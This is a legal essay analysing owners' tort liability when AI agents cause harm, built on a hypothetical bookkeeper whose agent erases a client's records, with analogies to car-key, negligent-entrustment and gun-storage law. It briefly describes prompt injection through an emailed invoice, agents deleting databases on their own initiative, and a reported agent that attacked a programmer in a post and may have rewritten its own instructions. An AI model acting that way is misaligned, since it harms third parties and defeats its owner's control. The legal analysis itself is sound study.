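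The wholesaler's strongest argument may be that it had already dealt with her. It gave her a login for a limited purpose, and she accepted it. A judge could decide that this relationship required her to protect the login, and the distinction between acts and omissions would then matter much less. A victim she had never dealt with, such as a company that the intruder attacked from her server, could not use this argument.

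On these facts, a California court could reasonably find a duty in the takeover version, though *Richards* makes this far from certain. A duty is easier to find in the other two versions because the agent was doing the owner's work with her credentials. When the agent acts on its own initiative, there is no third party to control, and the ordinary duty to manage her own equipment carefully should apply.

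### Whether the precautions were worth their cost

An owner breaches the duty of care by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. American courts and scholars often express this test as a formula, taken from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In that case, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, P is replaced by the reduction in probability.

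Suppose that closing the control page and keeping up with updates would cost the bookkeeper $300 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $200,000 loss from 2% to 0.5%. These figures are invented. The precautions would reduce the expected loss from $4,000 a year (2% of $200,000) to $1,000. Spending $300 would therefore avoid $3,000 in expected losses each year, so skipping the precautions was careless.

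In practice she could not have known that the chance was 2%, because there are counts of exposed control pages but no comparable count of how many led to a loss for an outsider. The legal test is what a reasonable person in her position would have believed at the time, so she did not need to know the true figure. The table uses the same $300 cost and $200,000 loss, with the precautions removing three-quarters of the risk in every case.

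| Yearly chance without precautions | Yearly chance with them | Expected loss avoided | Careless to skip them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | $3,000 | Yes |
| 0.4% | 0.1% | $600 | Yes |
| 0.2% | 0.05% | $300 | Evenly balanced |
| 0.04% | 0.01% | $60 | No |

The break-even point is a risk of 0.2% a year, or one in 500. A court would only have to decide whether a reasonable bookkeeper would have put the risk above that, without finding the exact probability. OpenClaw's documentation warns against exposing the control page, so it is hard for her to claim she thought the risk was negligible. An owner whose hosting company told her it had secured the agent would have a much stronger defense.

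Uncertainty matters more when a precaution is expensive. Suppose the bookkeeper could also approve every step the agent takes, which would take ten minutes a day for 250 working days, or about $2,080 a year at $50 an hour. If this cut the remaining risk from 0.5% to 0.2%, it would save only $600, so she could reasonably decline. Approving only deletions and payments might take five hours a year, or $250, and give most of the same protection. The wholesaler should therefore say exactly which precaution she ought to have taken.

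Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, thinks that the unpredictability and opacity of AI make the Hand formula difficult to apply. He would hold users responsible to the extent that they can make an informed decision about using the system. By that standard, an accountancy firm with an IT department should have to take more precautions than a self-employed bookkeeper, but both should have to address a risk that the instructions describe.

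Even when an owner is careful, some risk remains. In the example it is 0.5% a year, and someone harmed despite the owner's care gets nothing from a negligence claim. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate harm to third parties.

### Whether the precautions would have prevented this loss

The wholesaler must next show that the loss would probably not have happened if the bookkeeper had been careful. The best evidence is specific, such as a log showing that the intruder used a flaw that a skipped update would have fixed. With that log, the wholesaler can prove the point without statistics.

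If the log is missing, the court may have only general loss rates as evidence. In the invented example, precautions cut the risk from 2% to 0.5%, so they would have prevented 75% of such losses. If the judge accepts statistics as proof, that 75% likelihood is enough for the wholesaler to recover the whole $200,000, because a civil claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not. If the precautions had cut the risk only to 1.2%, they would have prevented 40% of such losses, and the wholesaler would recover nothing.

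Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice. When it is unclear whether a doctor's mistake caused the harm, some courts award the patient damages in proportion to the lost chance of avoiding it. The wholesaler would get $80,000 in the 40% case and, in the 75% case, $150,000 instead of the full amount. This would help victims whose evidence is incomplete, but American courts have mostly confined the rule to medicine.

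### The thief, the planted instruction and the agent's own choice

Even if the bookkeeper's carelessness contributed to the loss, she may argue that a later event was a superseding cause, which would relieve her of liability.

If an intruder took over the agent, the owner would argue that the intruder's crime relieves her of liability. Under the Restatement (Second), a deliberate crime can relieve a careless person, but not if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct careless. The court in *Ross* applied an earlier version of this rule to the truck thief. Almost the only reason to close a control page is to keep intruders out, so a court that finds the owner careless for leaving it open can hardly excuse her because an intruder came in. Traynor reasoned similarly in *Richards* that if Stanley had owed the motorcyclist a duty, the thief's bad driving would not have relieved her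 of liability.

Carelessness does not make an owner liable for harm it did not contribute to. A footnote in *Ross* explains that the truck's owner would not have been liable if the meddler had merely released the brake and let the truck roll downhill, because the key would have played no part. Similarly, the open control page cannot make the bookkeeper liable for a loss that began with an emailed invoice.

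The distance between the owner's carelessness and the harm also matters. In *Casey v. Corson and Gruman Company* (1955), someone took a truck from a business's lot in Washington and crashed it many hours later, south of Petersburg, Virginia. The court held that the crash was too remote from the owner's carelessness in time, place and circumstances. Physical distance matters little on the internet, but a long delay or a change of hands might matter. If the intruder copied the wholesaler's login and sold it, and the buyer used it six months later, the bookkeeper would have a reasonable argument for escaping liability.

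Planting an instruction is also a deliberate wrong, so the same rule applies when an agent is misled, but the carelessness is different. The wholesaler would have to argue that the owner was careless to let the agent read email from anyone while it could delete records without approval. This is dangerous because somebody could email the agent a harmful instruction. An invoice containing one would then be the expected result of her carelessness, and would not relieve her of responsibility.

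When the agent acts on its own initiative, no other person intervenes. The law treats the agent as a tool, so its choice is closer to a machine malfunction than to a stranger's crime. Yao's rule that owners are not vicariously liable for drift should not protect the owner from a claim that she carelessly gave the agent too much power. A better defense would be that she could not have foreseen what it did.

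### How precisely the owner must have foreseen the harm

Whether the harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how specifically one describes it. Few bookkeepers would predict that an agent asked to resolve mismatches would erase a wholesaler's order history, but many would accept that software that can delete records might delete the wrong ones.

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues for the general description, at least when courts decide whether there is a duty. American courts consider foreseeability at three points. Judges use it to decide whether a duty exists, and juries use it to decide whether the defendant was careless and whether the harm was too remote. States differ in how they treat foreseeability when deciding duty. Oregon in effect presumes that harm was foreseeable. Iowa and Nebraska also presume a duty but let strong policy reasons displace it. New York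 courts look closely at the facts of each case, which gives defendants a chance to end the claim before a jury hears it.

Abungu would instead have the last group of courts treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as part of one broad category of foreseeable harm when they decide whether there was a duty of care. In his example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list and the patient dies. The family would not have to show that the developer could have predicted that particular error. The jury would still consider the details when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care and whether the death was too remote.

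He justifies this by arguing that developers chose to make AI hard to predict. They prefer complex models to simpler, more transparent ones because the complex models perform better, and they let agents choose their own steps instead of coding every decision. He argues that it would be unfair for developers to escape liability by pointing to unpredictability they created.

Abungu's proposal covers only developers and only personal injury, so it does not directly apply to the bookkeeper. She did not choose how the model works, but she did decide what it could access and whether it needed approval before acting, which is a smaller choice of the same kind. The wholesaler can therefore fairly argue for describing the risk in general terms, but only for the powers she granted and could have withheld.

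The opposing view is that owners cannot foresee an agent's choices in useful detail. Krook (2026) describes this as part of a "responsibility gap" in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. He says that the user gives the prompt but cannot predict how the agent will act, and that planted text or errors may lead it away from the request. Krook writes mainly about criminal law, and he proposes strict liability for risks that are common knowledge rather than concluding that users should go free. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland, whom Abungu discusses, go further on tort, arguing that an AI's unforeseeable actions often break the causal link between a person's mistake and the harm.

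This is more convincing about particular acts than about general risks. Herbosch, in *Liability for AI Agents*, accepts that developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate what an AI system will do. As Abungu reads him, Herbosch still thinks a developer or user can be liable if the category of harm was foreseeable. Negligence law already treats other risks this way. For example, a drunk driver can be liable without foreseeing which pedestrian will be in the road.

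The date of the loss also matters. By late 2026, after widely reported incidents of agents deleting an inbox and a company's database, an owner could hardly call accidental deletion unforeseeable. An owner who installed OpenClaw in its first week had much less warning. Some acts may still be too strange to fairly call foreseeable just because they fit a general category of harm. MJ Rathbun's owner had asked it for code contributions and blog posts, and its personal attack on Scott Shambaugh was a less obvious risk of that work than bad code.

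A victim can still lose when the court uses a general description. In *Murphy v. Pina*, the court repeated California's rule that judges should consider the general category of conduct when deciding on duty, but the owner won. In *Richards*, the judges accepted that the risk was foreseeable but refused to recognise a duty for other reasons. Abungu's reform would help in courts where foreseeability is the obstacle, but not where judges have decided that owners should not be liable for what thieves do.

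### Money lost without damage to property

The wholesaler could succeed on duty, breach and causation and still recover nothing. United States law imposes no general duty to avoid causing pure economic loss by carelessness, and English law takes much the same position. The main reason is that a single mistake can cause financial losses to thousands of people who deal with the victim, and it is hard to find a sensible limit to liability.

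In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a power cable and shut down a steel factory. The outage damaged the metal in the furnace, and the factory recovered £368 for the damage and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It also lost £1,767 in profit on four more batches that it could not process while the power was off. It recovered none of that profit because those batches were not physically damaged.

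This rule matters more for agents than for cars or guns. The plaintiffs in the car-key cases had broken bones or worse, while the victims in most of the 2026 agent incidents lost money, data or time.

One of the wholesaler's two ways round the rule is to rely on its relationship with the bookkeeper. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), the Supreme Court of California let a restaurant recover lost profits from a contractor who was slow to finish work on its premises, although the two had no contract. The court considered how closely the work affected the restaurant and how predictable the loss was, among other factors. The bookkeeper knew exactly whose records her login could reach, so an endless line of claimants is less of a worry here. English courts ask whether the defendant assumed responsibility to the claimant, and accepting a login for a limited purpose is some evidence of that. Neither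 argument would help the wholesaler's customers if their deliveries were late.

The wholesaler could instead argue that erased data is damaged property. If it is, the wholesaler can claim the cost of rebuilding the records and probably the profits it lost because they were gone. American courts have disagreed on this, mostly in insurance disputes. In 2000, a federal court in Arizona held that Ingram Micro, a technology distributor, had suffered "physical damage" when a power cut wiped programming from its computers. In 2003, a federal appeals court held that data and software were not "tangible property" under America Online's insurance policy. Both courts were interpreting the wording of a contract, so neither decision binds a judge in a negligence case.

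New York's highest court held in 2007 that conversion, the civil wrong of taking or controlling someone else's property, can apply to electronic records. That would help the wholesaler against the intruder but less against the bookkeeper, because conversion requires an intentional act and she was only careless.

In England, the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that something can be property even if it fits neither of the two traditional categories, physical things and enforceable rights. It leaves the courts to decide what qualifies, and they have traditionally refused to treat information as property. The wholesaler could argue instead that erasing data physically alters the disk that holds it. An English criminal court accepted this in a hacker's case in 1991, and a German appeal court in Karlsruhe reached a similar result in a civil case in 1995.

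The disk argument depends on who owns the disk. In English law, a claimant must generally have owned or possessed the damaged thing when the damage occurred. Many firms keep their records on a cloud company's servers. If the wholesaler rented its storage this way, the damaged disk belonged to the cloud company, which lost nothing it would want to sue for.

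## Decide whether the owner entrusted power to an unfit agent

Traynor's comparison in *Richards v. Stanley* relied on an older rule that someone who lends a car is careless only if there is reason to think the borrower is unfit to drive it. Lawyers call a breach of this rule negligent entrustment. The wholesaler has good reason to claim it because handing something over is an act, so the bookkeeper could no longer argue that she had merely failed to secure the agent. But the wholesaler would have to show what she handed over and to whom.

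### The elements of the claim

Most states take the rule from two sections of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under § 308, which a Colorado Bar Association article quotes, a person who controls a thing or an activity is negligent if they let someone else use the thing or engage in the activity when they know or should know that the other person is likely to create an unreasonable risk of harm to others. Under § 390, a person who supplies a chattel (a movable thing) is liable for the resulting physical harm if they know or have reason to know that the recipient is likely to use it dangerously "because of his youth, inexperience, or otherwise".

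In *Martell v. Driscoll* (2013), the Kansas Supreme Court allowed a claim against Leroy Driscoll for letting Travis Driscoll drive his car. The claim alleged that Leroy knew Travis had a suspended licence, drank almost every day and had been caught driving drunk several times. Travis failed to give way at a turn and was badly hurt. Unusually, the claim was brought on behalf of the driver, not another road user. The court listed four elements: the owner entrusted a chattel, the recipient was incompetent, the owner knew or had reason to know this, and the incompetence caused the harm.

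The last element limits the claim to harm caused by the recipient's unfitness. If another driver had hit Travis while he was sober and waiting at a red light, his drinking history would have been irrelevant.

The agent's owner must also have controlled the thing entrusted, but need not have owned it. Under Colorado law, the supplier must possess the thing or have a right to possess it, according to the chapter *Elements Defined*. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corporation* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court cited with approval a case in which a bystander was liable for handing a gun to its owner during a fistfight. The bookkeeper therefore gains little by pointing out that the login belonged to the wholesaler.

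It also does not matter whether the supplier lends, sells or gives the thing away. In *Delana v. CED Sales, Inc* (2016), Janet Delana telephoned a gun shop and begged the manager not to sell her daughter a gun. She said her daughter was severely mentally ill and had bought a gun there the month before and tried to kill herself. She gave her daughter's full name, birth date and social security number. Two days later the manager sold the daughter a gun, and within an hour the daughter had shot her father dead. The Supreme Court of Missouri let the mother's claim for negligent entrustment proceed.

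Delana needed to claim negligent entrustment because a federal statute bars most ordinary negligence suits against gun sellers but exempts that claim. No such statute protects the owners of AI agents, so the wholesaler can sue for ordinary negligence. Adding a negligent entrustment claim is worthwhile only if it is easier to prove.

### An unfit person at the controls

The doctrine applies easily when an owner lets an unfit person use the agent. Suppose the bookkeeper hires a temporary assistant and gives him the agent's password, although she knows his last employer fired him for altering customer records. He orders the agent to erase the wholesaler's records. The agent is the thing she supplied, the assistant is the recipient, and his known habit caused the loss.

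Inexperience can also make an assistant unfit. The bookkeeper may have meant to let him only look up invoices, but anyone with OpenClaw's shared password has full operator powers. If he has never used an agent and she gives him no training, a vague instruction such as "tidy up the duplicates" could do as much damage as a malicious one.

The claim is weaker if she connects the agent to a shared Slack channel and lets everyone in it give it orders. She has given the group control, but the wholesaler would still have to show that she had reason to distrust the member who caused the harm, or that the group as a whole plainly could not use the agent safely.

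### When the agent is the recipient

In the bookkeeper example, however, no unfit person was using the agent with her permission. The wholesaler's complaint is that she gave its login to the agent. On this reading, the login is the thing entrusted and the agent is the unfit recipient. It is doubtful that a password is a chattel, but this is a fairly small problem because § 308 also covers activities under the owner's control. The larger problem is that § 308 requires a "third person", and an AI agent is not a legal person.

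The best argument for extending the doctrine is that owners should not owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human assistant with software. Ayres and Balkin (2024) make this argument in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, and would hold people liable for negligently employing an AI program that is not properly trained and regulated. If the bookkeeper had given the login to a clerk known to delete whatever he could not reconcile, the wholesaler would have a good claim against her, and it is hard to see why that claim should fail because the clerk was a program.

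Under existing cases, the recipient also need not be someone the law can blame. Florida courts have held people liable for entrusting guns to children. In *Delana*, the claim against the shop went ahead even though a court had accepted the daughter's plea of not guilty by reason of mental disease. These claims depended on the supplier's own knowledge and choice.

But the doctrine addresses a problem that software doesn't create. People are usually entitled to assume that another adult will behave responsibly, so the law needs a special rule for a lender who has reason to know better. Nobody is entitled to assume that about a tool, and owners must already use tools with reasonable care, whether or not anyone calls the tools incompetent. Treating the agent as a recipient could make the victim's case harder, because the victim would have to prove what the owner knew about the agent's fitness.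 Some versions also require that the recipient was negligent, and strictly speaking a program can't be.

Describing the agent as a separate actor is also risky. Kolt (2026) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that a naive use of the control test for employees and contractors would reward owners for leaving their agents unsupervised. A California statute, AB 316, deals with part of this problem. According to Yao, it prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defense. But the owner could still argue that the loss was unforeseeable.

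On balance, the case against extending negligent entrustment to AI agents is stronger. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) treats the law on people who act for others as a description of harms to avoid and goals to meet, not as rules to apply directly to software. A court could use negligent entrustment in the same way, drawing on its cases on knowledge to decide whether an owner was careless, without treating the program as a borrower.

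### Why a stolen agent was not entrusted

Neither version of the doctrine applies to a takeover, because the bookkeeper entrusted nothing to the intruder, who acted without permission. *Elements Defined* describes a Colorado federal court that reached the same conclusion about a defendant who had not entrusted the thing that caused the harm.

The wholesaler's lawyer might reply that the owner entrusted the login to an agent that was unfit to guard it. But the agent was unfit only because the owner had left its control page open and skipped its updates, so this is the same claim as ordinary negligence and raises the same arguments about duty and the stranger's crime.

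There may be an exception when an owner leaves the agent within reach of a particular person she has reason to fear. In *Foster v. Arthur* (1988), which the Florida Supreme Court discussed in *Kitchen*, a gun owner was liable for making a gun accessible to someone she knew or should have known was likely to misuse it. An owner would be in a similar position if she left a dismissed employee's login working after the employee had threatened revenge. A case involving an anonymous intruder from the internet is too different from these for the exception to apply.

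### Proving what the owner knew

The two Restatement sections set slightly different tests. "Reason to know", in § 390, means the owner already had information from which a reasonable person would have drawn the conclusion. "Should know", in § 308, also covers facts a reasonable person would have made the effort to learn. An owner who never read the instructions could therefore fall under § 308 but not § 390.

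The table shows how a court might treat the likely evidence against the bookkeeper.

| Evidence | If she had seen it | If she had not |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent had already deleted the wrong records | Usually enough | Enough under "should know" if a reasonable owner would have checked its log |
| A warning in the installation instructions | Strong proof of the risk it describes | Probably enough under "should know", since she connected the software to another firm's records |
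| A security notice about a flaw | Proof that she knew of that flaw, but not that the agent made bad decisions | Weak, because OpenClaw had 470 advisories in eleven weeks, although she could have installed updates without reading them |
| The developer's own test results | Strong if the tests covered similar work | None if the developer kept them private |

Private test results may matter more in a claim against the developer than in one against the bookkeeper, because it would be unfair to treat the bookkeeper as knowing what only the developer had seen. Kolt points out that outsiders have little information about how the leading companies test their systems, and suggests allocating liability partly according to who had access to that information.

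Knowledge can also come from signs that someone chose to ignore. In *Kitchen*, a K-Mart clerk sold a rifle to a man who, by his own account, had drunk a fifth of whiskey and a case of beer. The clerk testified that the man did not seem drunk, but the buyer's handwriting was so bad that the clerk had to fill in the federal form for him. The buyer then shot his former girlfriend and left her paralysed. K-Mart had a policy against selling guns to drunk customers, which the court treated as a sign that the company recognised the danger.

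An owner's written rules for an agent could be evidence of the same kind. PocketOS's safety rules, for example, show that the company had thought about the risk of deletion. They are also some evidence of care, though not much if the company knew the agent might break them and left a powerful token within its reach.

### Is a general reputation for error enough?

Under the official commentary to § 390, the recipient's earlier misconduct is one way to prove knowledge, but it is not required. Other ways are to show that the recipient belongs to a class "notoriously incompetent to use the chattel safely" or lacks the necessary training or experience.

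Evidence that AI models make mistakes should not be enough, though, to prove that an owner knew its agent was unfit, since it would prove the same against every owner. Young drivers have more accidents than older ones, but a parent is not careless merely for lending a car to a licensed twenty-year-old. The agent's reputation should concern the failure that caused the loss and the power that made it harmful. Agents are known to be vulnerable to instructions planted in the text they read. That counts against an owner whose agent can delete another firm's records, but hardly against one whose agent can only draft replies.

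Reputation is also better evidence about software than about people. One twenty-year-old's crash reveals very little about other twenty-year-olds, but two copies of the same agent, running the same model with similar settings, have so much more in common that a well-documented failure in one is a fair warning about the other. For the same reason, an agent's clean record is weaker evidence after the owner switches it to a different model.

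Some courts would probably require more. *Elements Defined*, a chapter on South Carolina law, explains that the state's Supreme Court refused to adopt either Restatement section. The court's older rule concerns drivers known to drink habitually. If judges applied that approach to agents, one earlier mistake might not be enough.

### Applying the test to MJ Rathbun's owner

The owner of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, ran it on a separate virtual machine. This protected the owner's personal data but not the people the agent wrote about. The owner had still entrusted the agent with a GitHub account and a blog.

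In a follow-up post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without the owner's direction, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. If the owner ordered the attack, entrustment doesn't matter, because the owner is responsible for their own attack. If the owner's account is true, whether they entrusted power to an unfit agent depends on the date.

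The agent's record gave the owner little warning before the attack. The owner's statement mentions no earlier attack, and OpenClaw had been popular for only about two weeks. The best evidence of a warning is the personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down. An owner who wrote those lines had reason to expect quarrels, though perhaps not invented accusations. But the agent may have written some of them. It was supposed to tell the owner about changes to the file, yet the owner did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. Under a "should know" test, a court could fairly fault the owner for letting the agent rewrite its own instructions and not checking them.

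The owner's position changed once the agent reported the angry reaction to its post. The owner replied, "you should act more professional", and left it running. The agent did not attack a second programmer, but if it had done so in the following days, that victim could easily have proved that the owner knew it was unfit.

Shambaugh would do better to sue for defamation, since § 390 covers only physical harm and he complains of harm to his reputation. Ayres and Balkin think people who publish AI-generated claims should take reasonable steps to check them first. MJ Rathbun's owner left both the checking and the decision to publish to the agent.

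### Applying it to the bookkeeper

A general reputation for error helps the wholesaler most if an invoice misled the agent, because security researchers had repeatedly demonstrated such attacks by late 2026. The bookkeeper's best answer would be an assurance from the hosting company that the agent could safely read invoices from strangers.

If the agent acted on its own initiative, its history matters more. Suppose in August it had deleted an apparent duplicate from her own accounts without asking, and she had restored the entry from a backup. She would have known that it sometimes resolves a mismatch by deleting one side, as it later did to the wholesaler. An email to the wrong client would have been a much weaker warning, because it would show that the agent made mistakes but not that it deleted things.

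If the owner's agent had made no earlier error, the wholesaler would have to prove what the owner knew from reports about other people's agents, such as the one that erased PocketOS's database. Those reports would be stronger evidence if the owner's agent used the same model or had similar access. Even with good proof of knowledge, the owner could argue that erased records are not physical harm, so the claim does not avoid the problem of pure economic loss.

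### Hiring, supervision and a parent's duty

Employers can be directly liable for choosing or managing workers badly. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) gives an example of negligent hiring, in which a store manager hires a known heavy drinker to make deliveries and the drinker assaults customers in their homes. Negligent supervision is a failure to train or oversee someone who then causes harm. Both depend on the employer's own carelessness, unlike vicarious liability, and neither requires the employer to have handed over a dangerous object.

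Supervision describes an unsecured agent better than entrustment does. Entrustment focuses on when the owner supplied the login, but an agent can change afterwards as it stores memories, edits its settings or moves to a new model. MJ Rathbun's owner did far worse in supervising the agent than in giving it access. Negligent hiring is less useful in a case against a small owner, who chooses an agent from limited public information, but it could fit a firm that ignored a safer product.

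Kolt suggests a rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents, modeled on § 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Under that section, a principal (the person an agent acts for) is liable for harm caused by carelessness in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" the agent. Kolt doubts whether liability should be limited to foreseeable harm, as it usually is, when an AI agent's behavior is so hard to predict. Existing law fits AI agents less well because it assumes a human worker, and many American courts require that worker to have committed a wrong of their own.

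Another possible model is the parent's duty in § 316 of the Restatement (Second). A parent must take reasonable care to control a young child who might hurt others, if the parent can do so and knows or should know that it is necessary. Like an agent, a child acts without orders and learns unpredictable things. The duty is also ongoing and applies even if the parent has lent the child nothing.

But parents cannot choose a child's abilities or switch the child off, and courts are cautious about blaming them for everything a child does. An agent's owner has much more control and deserves less leniency. The section also covers only intentional harm and the risk of bodily harm. Several family cases that look relevant are about entrustment. The Kansas Supreme Court cites a case in which a mother was responsible for her 20-year-old son's driving because she let him use her car though she knew he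 drove badly, not because she was his mother.

Section 307 of the Restatement is less famous than these rules but fits better. It makes it negligent to use "an instrumentality, whether a human being or thing", that one knows or should know is so incompetent, inappropriate or defective that using it creates an unreasonable risk. The wholesaler would have to show only that the bookkeeper used something unsuitable for the job, without having to treat the agent as a borrower, an employee or a child.

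The Supreme Court of Rhode Island's *Harvey v. Corr* (1960) shows how the rule applies to an owner who had no warning. The steering failed on a thirteen-year-old Chevrolet, which hit a parked car and started a chain of collisions. The driver had kept the car greased and oiled and knew of no defect in it. The court held that anyone driving a car of that age should have it inspected at reasonable intervals, and there was no evidence that he had. The bookkeeper could likewise say that her agent had never deleted anything by mistake, but that would be a poor defense if she had connected it to the wholesaler's live records without first testing it on a copy.

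## See what a gun-storage law would add

A statute can change the result of a negligence case, as the locking ordinance did in *Ross v. Hartman*. No such law required the bookkeeper to secure her agent, so the wholesaler has to persuade a judge that she owed it a duty and then argue about which precautions were worth taking. A legislature could settle both points in advance.

The closest model is the child-access-prevention law, which penalises an adult for leaving a gun where a child can get it or for giving a child a gun.

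### What triggers liability

In July 2024 the research organisation RAND, which keeps a database of state gun laws, counted 27 states and Washington, D.C., that penalised negligent storage. Another nine penalised only recklessly providing a gun to a child, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Do child access prevention laws prevent gun violence?* The laws in those nine states are weaker because they cover only adults who knew about the risk, not those who merely should have known. The total was similar on 1 January 2025, when MacAllister, Miller and Swanson (2025) counted 35 states and D.C. in *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide*.

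Storage laws also differ in how much has to happen before the adult is liable. Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, sorts them on that basis in *Which states have secure storage, also known as child access prevention, laws?* It lists 26 states, one fewer than RAND's count of negligent-storage laws. The last row of the table is RAND's figure.

| What makes the adult liable | States | Example |
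|---|---|---|
| Leaving a gun unsecured whenever it is outside the owner's immediate control | 6 | California |
| Leaving a gun where a child may get it or is likely to | 7 | New York |
| Leaving a gun unsecured, but only once a child gets it | 13 | Florida |
| Recklessly giving a child a gun | 9 | Georgia |

### California and Florida compared

California has three degrees of criminal storage, and since 2026 it has also had a separate rule for guns kept at home. Florida has one statute on storage and another on culpable negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness.

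| | California, criminal storage | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Guns covered | Any gun on premises the adult controls | Loaded guns on premises the adult controls |
| Age of the child | Under 18 | Under 16 |
| Mental state | The adult knows or reasonably should know that a child is likely to get the gun | The same for the misdemeanor; culpable negligence for the felony |
| Storage alone | Up to six months in jail | No penalty |
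| Child takes the gun out in public | Up to one year | Up to 60 days |
| Child kills or seriously injures someone | Up to three years | Up to five years |
| Main defenses | Locked container, reasonably secure place, locking device, gun carried or close at hand, illegal entry | Locked container, reasonably secure place, trigger lock, gun carried or close at hand, unlawful entry |

Suppose a father leaves a loaded pistol in an unlocked drawer, knowing that his 15-year-old daughter often looks there for batteries. In California he has committed an offense before she opens the drawer. In Florida he has broken a duty to lock the pistol up, but he faces no penalty unless she takes it out in public, handles it dangerously or hurts someone. If she were 17, Florida's law would not apply.

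Both states excuse the father if a child gets the pistol through a break-in, so the front door counts as a barrier even if the pistol was in an open drawer.

California's new rule applies whether or not children are involved. Anyone who keeps a gun at home must lock it with a state-approved device or in a suitable safe unless an authorised user is carrying it or has it under ready control. The first two violations bring only a fine, and a third is a misdemeanor.

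### How a breach can prove carelessness

A fine goes to the state and does not compensate the person who was shot, but the victim may be able to use the breach in a civil claim under a doctrine called negligence per se. Under § 14 of the Restatement (Third), breaking a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. The jury then does not have to weigh the precaution against the risk. The victim must still prove that the breach caused the harm.

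A claim based on a statute can fail if the statute was meant to prevent a different kind of harm. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that a public health order required, and waves washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the owner of the sheep lost because the order was meant to stop disease from spreading. The wholesaler could lose in the same way if a law requiring owners to secure their agents were meant only to protect privacy, since the agent destroyed the wholesaler's records without revealing them to anyone.

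Section 15 of the Restatement excuses someone who made a reasonable attempt to comply or who had no reason to know the facts that made the statute apply. A bookkeeper could rely on this section if her hosting company had assured her that the control page was closed.

States disagree about how much breaking a gun-storage law should count toward liability. Connecticut makes a person who breaks its law strictly liable when someone barred from having the gun gets it and injures another person. In Oregon, a breach is negligence per se if the gun injures a person or damages property within two years, and the owner cannot use having acted reasonably as a defense. Maryland's storage statute does not allow a breach to be used as evidence of negligence.

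California presumes that a person who violates a statute was careless, but the defendant can rebut the presumption. It covers only death or injury to a person or property, so the wholesaler would still have to argue that erased records are property. California appeal courts have also held that the presumption concerns whether a defendant breached a duty of care and does not create that duty. A storage law for agents that had no provision on civil claims might therefore leave *Richards v. Stanley* as an obstacle for the bookkeeper.

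Elsewhere, judges have relied partly on gun laws to find that a duty exists. In *Jupin v. Kask* (2006), Sharon Kask let her partner keep guns in her house, where his adult son, who had a history of violence, could come and go. The son took one and shot a police officer with it. The highest court in Massachusetts held that Kask owed the officer a duty to make sure the guns were secure, and cited the state's gun laws in support.

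English law has no doctrine of "negligence per se". An English court would decide whether Parliament intended a breach of the statute to give the victim a right to damages, so a statute on AI agents would need to settle that point expressly.

### Parents convicted under homicide law

Prosecutors can sometimes charge parents over a child's shooting without a storage law. On 30 November 2021, 15-year-old Ethan Crumbley killed four students at Oxford High School in Michigan. The state had no storage law until 2023, but prosecutors charged his parents, James and Jennifer Crumbley, with four counts each of involuntary manslaughter, alleging gross negligence.

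The evidence concerned what the parents knew about their son. They had bought him the pistol four days before the shooting. According to Michigan Public (2024), the prosecution argued that they ignored his mental health needs, gave him a gun and failed to secure it. The day before the shooting, a teacher saw him looking up ammunition on his phone, and his mother texted him that he had to learn not to get caught. On the morning of the shooting, the school showed both parents a drawing of a gun on which he had written "help me". They left him at school and did not mention the pistol.

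The Michigan Court of Appeals sent the case to trial in March 2023. It reasoned that the killings would not have happened if the parents had not bought the gun, or had taken their son home after seeing the drawing (Michigan Public, 2023). Separate juries convicted the parents in early 2024, and each parent was sentenced to 10 to 15 years.

In June 2025 the trial judge refused both parents new trials despite finding that prosecutors had withheld agreements with two key witnesses, Bridge Michigan reports. Both parents have appealed. Jennifer Crumbley argues that she had no legal duty to stop her son from committing deliberate crimes, according to CBS News' *Jennifer Crumbley asks appeals court to throw out her involuntary manslaughter convictions*. Her argument is close to the rule that protects owners from liability for a stranger's crime. In July 2025 the Michigan Supreme Court refused to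 release her during the appeal, according to Michigan Public's *MI Supreme Court denies Jennifer Crumbley release request* (2025).

Georgia's law on giving guns to minors covered only pistols and revolvers. Colin Gray gave his son a rifle for Christmas in 2023, about seven months after sheriff's deputies had questioned them both about an online threat to attack a school. In September 2024 the boy, then 14, used it to kill two students and two teachers at Apalachee High School. A jury convicted Gray of second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter, as WPLG's *Father who gave his son the gun* (2026) reports. In Georgia, second-degree murder covers a death caused by cruelty to a child, which can be proved by criminal negligence without any intention to kill. On 30 July 2026 a judge sentenced Gray to 15 years, according to Scripps News' *Father who gave gun to Apalachee High School shooter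 sentenced* (2026). Any appeal would still be at an early stage.

In both cases the parents had warnings about a particular boy, whereas the bookkeeper had no warning about any particular intruder. The harm in her case was also erased records, not a homicide. She is more like the father with the unlocked drawer. If nothing worse had happened, only a storage law would apply to him.

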